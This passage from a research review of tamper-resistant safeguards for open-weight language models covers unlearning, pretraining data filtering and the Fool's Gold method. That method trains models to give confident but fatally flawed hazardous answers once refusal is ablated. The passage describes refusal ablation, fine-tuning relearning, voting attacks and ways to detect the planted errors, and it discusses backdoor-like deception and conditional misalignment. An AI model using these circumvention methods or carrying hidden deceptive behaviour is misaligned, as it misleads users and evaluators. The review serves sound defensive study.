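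MCU works best when combined with two earlier methods, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking trains the MLP layers so that their outputs on hazardous text are perpendicular to the original outputs. CIR (Sondej and Yang, 2025) removes dominant directions from the gradient before each update. The table gives percentage scores for Llama-3.1 8B on versions of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Each arrow runs from the score after unlearning to the score after retraining on separate facts. The last column gives MMLU scores for the cyber and biology runs.

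| Method | Cyber | Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8, 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8, 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0, 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7, 64.5 |

RMU damages general ability, and nearly all the cyber knowledge returns after retraining. With the full combination, the retrained model scores about 7 points above guessing on cyber questions, compared with 33 points for the original model, and close to guessing on biology. Its MMLU score barely changes. CIR accounts for more of this improvement than MCU. Adding MCU to plain RMU made almost no difference on cyber, where the retrained model still scored 53.9%.

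These results are much better than anything from 2024, but it isn't clear how much more retraining the combination would withstand. The formula implies that a hundred times as many steps would reverse 95% of the change along the minor direction in the example. Xiao and colleagues argue that this won't happen in practice, because the signals along minor directions differ from one training example to the next and cancel out. Their theory treats training as approximately linear, so the argument needs testing against longer and more varied attacks.

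*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained models that had gone through several other well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. Some slowed it down, but only at small learning rates. The paper didn't test MCU, which appeared later.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports another partial success with BECON, a method that changes the model so that retraining progresses more slowly. Retraining on 60 examples raised Zephyr 7B's biology score to 63% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 36% when BECON was added. The attacker trained on samples from the forget set, so some of the gain could be new learning, although 60 examples are probably too few to teach a model much biology.

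All these scores come from multiple-choice questions, and nobody has had an expert read what the unlearned models write.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Retraining can't recover knowledge that a model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without material related to biological threats.

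The filter can work in two stages. The first flags any document containing two or more terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. In the second, a small classifier selects which flagged documents to remove. The stronger version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a final phase with more specialised text. The weaker version uses the classifier in the final phase and removes 5.0% of documents there. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

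Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so a score well above the 25% expected from guessing needn't reflect knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear loss.

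The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subject. Earlier safeguards typically failed within dozens or hundreds of steps. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breakers, had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. An attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of restoring access to what it already knows, and that takes far more data.

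Even so, 10,000 steps doesn't take much computing, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, and point out that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because Li and colleagues give it as the cost of developing 4,157 expert-written questions, whereas the fine-tuning attack used existing documents.

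A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Circuit breakers made the filtered model much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues observe that the model adds little here, because a user who can find the text could read it themselves. That is a fair point about looking up a single fact, but it applies less to a stronger model that could combine dozens of papers into a plan.

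They also added documents with false biology to the training data, to misinform the models as well as keep them ignorant. Roger had listed this approach among his hopes for removing information. Adding the false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

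### What filtering costs

Developers have to filter data before pretraining, so filtering does nothing for models that are already public, and an attacker can keep using one of those if it is good enough. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after training can fully fix it only by training again. Roger adds that experiments on small models may not predict what a large one can work out from the remaining text. The *Deep Ignorance* models don't settle this, because they are small by current standards and were not competitive even with others of their size.

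Filters also remove harmless text. In the final training phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged, which roughly indicates how much of the text a simple word filter removes is harmless. Filtering's effect on harmless work in the same field is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues measured it with high-school and college biology questions, but excluded MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap with the hazardous material. A vaccine researcher would want to know how the model does on those subjects.

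Filtering has also been much less successful against harmful behaviour in general. Models trained without toxic and other harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, whereas facts about a virus come from a small number of documents. If so, filtering can remove knowledge but is a poor way to make a model refuse.

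### Can pretraining make refusal harder to remove?

Some developers shape a model's refusals during pretraining by changing the text as well as filtering it. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested which of these changes survive directional ablation. They compared six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on raw data and the second only on data rated safe. The other four added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, and three of those also added tags marking harmful material, examples of refusals, or both.

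Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit. The version with rewritten text alone refused the most harmful requests before the edit but lost many of those refusals after it. Adding tags or refusal examples reduced the loss, and the version with everything lost the least. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the refusal signal more widely in the model. They also call training on refusals alone fragile, but none of their six versions was trained that way.

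The edit may have been weak. As they describe it, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations before looking for the main direction of variation, which removes the difference between averages that the usual estimate relies on. A Qwen3 model lost no refusals under their edit, although Muhamed and colleagues' edit easily unlocked an undefended Qwen3 8B. The ranking of the six versions may still be informative, but the best one needs to be retested with a better estimate. The experiment also measured only refusals, not what the models are capable of.

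### Can dangerous and harmless knowledge be separated?

The entanglement argument against projection also applies to unlearning and filtering. Nearly every dangerous ability is also useful, and a model that can reason may work out the missing knowledge. For example, if facts A and B together imply C, removing C alone achieves little. The developer also has to remove A or B, or damage the model's reasoning.

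Roger accepts part of this. He agrees that removing information can't make a model help students with security exercises but not help criminals with the same techniques, since both uses need the same knowledge. But he replies that other knowledge, mainly in virology, is narrow and very hard to rediscover from scratch. A model can't deduce the results of laboratory experiments from general biology, so the A-and-B argument is weaker there. Most users also never need this knowledge, so losing it matters less.

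The evidence fits this reply reasonably well for biology. Filtering removed specialised knowledge without apparent loss elsewhere. CUT left knowledge of college biology mostly intact but damaged knowledge of introductory virology, so developers may have to remove some harmless knowledge along with the harmful. That might be acceptable for a general-purpose assistant but not for a model meant for virologists.

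Cybersecurity looks harder, because attack and defence share much more of their everyday knowledge. MCU's low cyber scores show that a model can lose the answers to a particular set of questions, but they don't measure whether it can still find and fix vulnerabilities. Chemistry may be harder still. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but didn't try to unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

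## Can a model be made unreliable once its refusal is gone?

Refusal hardening is meant to stop a model from answering an attacker, and unlearning and filtering are meant to leave it without the knowledge to answer usefully. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich accepts that the attacker will remove refusal and trains the model to give many wrong answers once that happens. These wrong answers stay fluent and confident, but each is meant to contain a critical error, such as a wrong quantity or a step out of order, that makes the whole procedure fail.

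The idea comes from computer security, where defenders plant fake documents and passwords for intruders to find. Russinovich focuses on chemical and biological weapons, where acting on a wrong answer wastes time and money. The attacker may still get some correct answers, but nothing marks them as correct. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights because he considers neither unlearning nor projection a reliable way to remove it.

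### Training in the attacked state

The method has four steps:

1. Collect hazardous requests that the original model always refuses. Remove refusal from a copy, and keep the answers that a judge model rates as genuinely harmful help.
2. Have the edited copy rewrite each answer with one critical element changed to a fixed false value. The topic, tone and format stay the same, with no warnings or hedging.
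3. Train the model to give these false answers while a simulated attack projects the refusal direction out of its layers' outputs. In the same steps, train the intact model to keep its original refusals and its normal behaviour on harmless requests.
4. Remove refusal from the result, sample 16 answers to each request, and train the model to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones. Repeat for up to eight rounds, under the same constraints.

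The third step minimises

L = −log f(false answer | x, r deleted) − log f(refusal | x) + 2 · KL

where x is a hazardous request, f is the probability that the model gives to a reply, and KL measures how far its output probabilities on harmless requests have moved from the original's. ReFAT and DDO also simulate the deletion during training, but they do it to preserve refusal.

The same weights therefore have to produce refusals before the edit and false answers after it. The edit probably triggers the false answers, because it deletes a component that is normally present on harmful requests, and later layers can respond when that component is missing.

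To test whether a model can learn this separation, Russinovich used a harmless marker string in place of false answers. He trained two versions of Qwen3 14B to open their replies to certain prompts with the marker, one under the simulated attack and the other with its activations intact. Both had the same constraints on refusals and harmless replies. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a reply opens with the marker, averaged over three training runs and 101 new prompts.

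| Training | Released model | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Under simulated attack | 0.55 | 99.98 |
| Ordinary | 78.31 | 0.14 |

Almost all of the 0.55% comes from one run, at 1.64%, while the other two were below 0.01%. The reversal is strong evidence that the model's state during training determines when the behaviour appears, especially because the final test used a newly derived edit. But the evidence comes from one model and a fixed string, which is much easier to learn than plausible errors across many subjects.

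### How often were the answers wrong?

Russinovich applied the full method to eight models and removed refusal afresh from each defended version. Before measuring how well the defence worked, he checked that the edited model wrote coherent text, refused few harmful requests and gave real help with them, so that a failed attack would not be counted as a successful defence.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then judged the answers by checking three to seven critical elements in each procedure and scoring the weakest one. An answer has a fatal flaw if its procedure fails as written and a layperson would not know why. The table shows the percentage of answers with a fatal flaw on requests not used in training.

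| Model | Edited original | Edited defended model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.6 | 20.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0 | 50.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.9 | 65.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6 | 89.9 | 71.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8 | 85.7 | 83.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.8 | 51.1 | 41.2 |

Seven models met the criteria he had registered beforehand, which required fatal flaws in at least 40% of answers and limited the side effects on the released model. In those seven, 51 to 90% of answers had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 points more than in the edited originals. Qwen3.5 9B failed, but the version he evaluated had been through only the first training stage, so its failure does not show that small models cannot learn the behaviour. Of the models that passed, gpt-oss-20b had the weakest result. Its original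 already gave fatally flawed answers 45% of the time, and on 100 fresh requests the defence added only 13.5 points.

The attack success rate would not show this effect, because a classifier that only checks for compliance would count the attack as a near-total success. On the most relevant part of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how useful a harmful answer appears, the edited Qwen3 14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. But among answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% had a fatal flaw with the defence, compared with 38% without it.

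The judge probably overstated the gain, however. A weapons expert who reviewed a blinded sample confirmed 86% of its fatal verdicts but also found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers it had passed. If the judge reports a rate f, the expert's corrected rate is roughly

0.857f + 0.404(1 − f)

For Qwen3 14B, this correction lowers the defended model's figure from 89.9% to about 81% and raises the undefended model's from 18.6% to about 49%, so the gain shrinks from 71 points to 32. Russinovich also estimates that the corrected gains are about half the automated ones. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on defended and undefended answers, which the audit gives some reason to doubt. It also relies on one expert, who could not decide on 39 of 140 answers. If the correction is roughly right, the undefended model was already unreliable, and the defence made it considerably worse.

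### Sampling many answers

An attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and take the most common value for each critical element. Suppose the correct value appears in 30% of answers. The attacker will choose it if the wrong values are scattered, with none above 10%, but will choose a false value if half the answers share it. The training data therefore use a fixed false value for each procedure.

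With 64 answers per request, this vote recovered a fully usable procedure on 8.3% of prompts for the defended Qwen3 14B, 25% for Gemma 4 31B and 62.5% for Qwen3.5 27B. Each test used only 24 prompts, so 8.3% is two successes. Russinovich calls the Qwen3.5 27B result an important failure and claims only that single answers from that model are unreliable. Three other models could not be tested this way because voting did not work reliably even on their undefended versions.

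An attacker might trust only clear winners. On Qwen3.5 27B, an attacker following this rule accepted 13 of 24 assembled procedures, and all 13 were correct. On a larger set of 74 prompts for Qwen3 14B, the attacker accepted 15 procedures, ten of which contained a false element. The defence can therefore mislead a careful attacker, but so far there is good evidence of this for only one model.

The result changes if the attacker has outside information. An attacker who could check every proposed value would get a correct procedure on 41.7% of prompts by voting across Qwen3 14B's answers. Checking could not recover the correct value for a fifth of the elements, because it never appeared in 64 answers. The paper's claim does not cover an attacker who can supply verified values from another source.

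Like DDO, the defence assumes that the attacker has no copy of the original model. The originals of all eight test models are already public, so these models were stand-ins for new releases.

A more serious gap is that the attacker may not need to edit the weights. When Russinovich used prompt-based attacks on the released, defended Qwen3 14B, it refused only 1.7% of requests. Its answers had fatal flaws 18.6% of the time, close to the original model's 20%. He treats this as a deliberate limit, because false answers from the unedited model would affect ordinary users. Still, the defence adds little if prompts alone can get the model to comply this easily.

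### Can further training repair the model?

Russinovich tried to repair the edited Qwen3 14B by training it on correct answers about harmless subjects. After the longer of two repairs, the share of answers with a fatal flaw had fallen from 83.4% to 42.4% and was still falling. But the answers had become vaguer rather than more accurate. The model still stated about 16% of critical elements correctly, compared with 52% for the undefended model.

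Training on hazardous answers from an unrelated model worked much better, although nobody had checked them. Fatal flaws fell to 29.5%, and the share of correct elements rose to 38%. The undefended model fell from 53% to 38% after the same training, so the defence no longer made any difference on this measure. When he trained on deliberately false answers instead, the repair failed, and the undefended model's share of correct elements dropped to 16%.

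This makes the restriction to attackers without verified information less reassuring. An attacker can partly repair the model using another open model with roughly correct knowledge, without verifying that model's answers. The repaired model was still worse than an edited copy with no defence.

Rewarding the model for compliance made its answers less reliable. After this reinforcement learning, 53 to 63% of its answers to new requests had fatal flaws, compared with 7 to 8% for the undefended model. A confident false answer looks compliant, so the reward reinforces it. Russinovich has not tested the adaptive fine-tuning attack that Zloczower and colleagues described in the first version of their paper.

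### Finding the false answers

With enough labelled examples, an attacker could detect many of the errors. A linear classifier on the activations of the edited Qwen3 14B ranked a flawed answer above a sound one 97% of the time, and a classifier using only the text did so 93% of the time. On the undefended model, the figure was at most 66%, so the defence makes flawed answers easier to recognise. Another text classifier in the same paper did little better than chance, so it is unclear how visible the errors are to someone reading the output.

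Filtering answers by activations keeps only about one in eight and cannot replace a false value with the right one. Voting with the classifier's help recovered a usable procedure on at most 13.6% of prompts.

Russinovich also searched for a direction whose removal would stop the false answers. Even with the judge's labels as a guide, the best direction did only about nine points better than random ones. Projection can remove this model's refusals but apparently not its false answers, which suggests that the trained behaviour, unlike refusal, does not depend on one compact signal.

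### Could a false answer be dangerous?

A procedure that fails can still injure the person who tries it or someone nearby, and it might be more hazardous than the correct version. The fatal-flaw score measures neither risk.

Russinovich acknowledges this problem and measured part of it. Judges rated 8.8% of the 1,408 false answers written for training as potentially more hazardous than the originals. They gave the same rating to 6.9% of answers from the edited defended models, compared with 1.3% of answers that undefended models got wrong on their own. He screened out such answers during training for only one model, and concludes that safe deployment would need much stronger checks. He has not released any defended model.

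Each false answer still gave correct values for about 12 to 37% of its critical elements on the models where he could measure this.

### Who else might be misled?

People download edited models for legitimate reasons, such as doing security research or avoiding needless refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, which makes it hard to track their use or assign responsibility for harm. Someone who downloads a model after many such changes might not know that the original developer had trained it to give false answers.

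The errors also spread beyond the training subjects. On 200 requests about other kinds of harm, 41% of the edited Qwen3 14B's answers had fatal flaws, compared with 8% without the defence. The effect on harmless laboratory questions was smaller. Across seven edited models, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 2.9 points, though it fell by 9.8 points for gpt-oss-20b. Even as released, with refusal intact, that model gave specific wrong answers about five points more often.

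The released models mostly changed little on the other tests. Their refusal rates stayed within two points of the originals', and their school mathematics scores fell by no more than one point. Unhelpfulness on harmless requests rose by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under the registered limit of 0.10. For two models, the margin of error extended past that limit.

Russinovich replies that a release would need a provenance signal and a clear notice that edited copies may state falsehoods confidently. These would help people who download directly from the developer, but anyone who uploads an edited copy can leave the notice out. Russinovich accepts that innocent users could be affected.

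Casper and colleagues argue that safety evaluators need to tamper with open models to measure their real risks. One such measure, in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, multiplies a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. Fool's Gold is designed to leave that accuracy unchanged and does nothing to keep compliance low, so the measure would show almost no benefit from it. Evaluators who judge the model's written answers could instead underestimate the hazardous knowledge in its weights.

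Better judges may be hard to build. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested popular automated judges on answers that only appeared harmful, and these answers fooled every judge. Russinovich found the same weakness in a benchmark that scores answers against expert-written lists. He falsified 24 high-scoring answers, and none of their scores fell. He recommends measuring correctness separately from compliance.

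### Training a model to deceive

Fool's Gold installs behaviour that stays hidden until someone changes the model in a particular way. Microsoft, where Russinovich works, similarly describes a model backdoor as hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training. The company has also published research towards a scanner for such behaviour, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A developer who uses Fool's Gold has a different purpose from an attacker, but a downstream user who finds the behaviour may have no way to tell why it was put there. Russinovich concedes that others could use his method to plant misleading behaviour, and he publishes ways to detect and measure it alongside the training method.

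Training on false answers might also cause the emergent misalignment that Nadaf studied, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice, and the false answers in Fool's Gold are meant to be subtle. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* advises against encouraging models to deceive even malicious users, because the habit could spread to other areas.

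The constraints on the released model keep its ordinary behaviour close to the original's, but this may not rule out hidden misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing harmless examples into bad training data can hide misalignment without removing it. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for replies in a code-like format.

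Removing refusal from a model trained with Fool's Gold could act as a similar trigger, causing more than false technical answers. The model may instead learn something narrower, because its errors obstruct harmful requests rather than harm an innocent user. Russinovich tested correctness, refusal and general ability, but those tests do not measure whether the edited models also became malicious on unrelated subjects.
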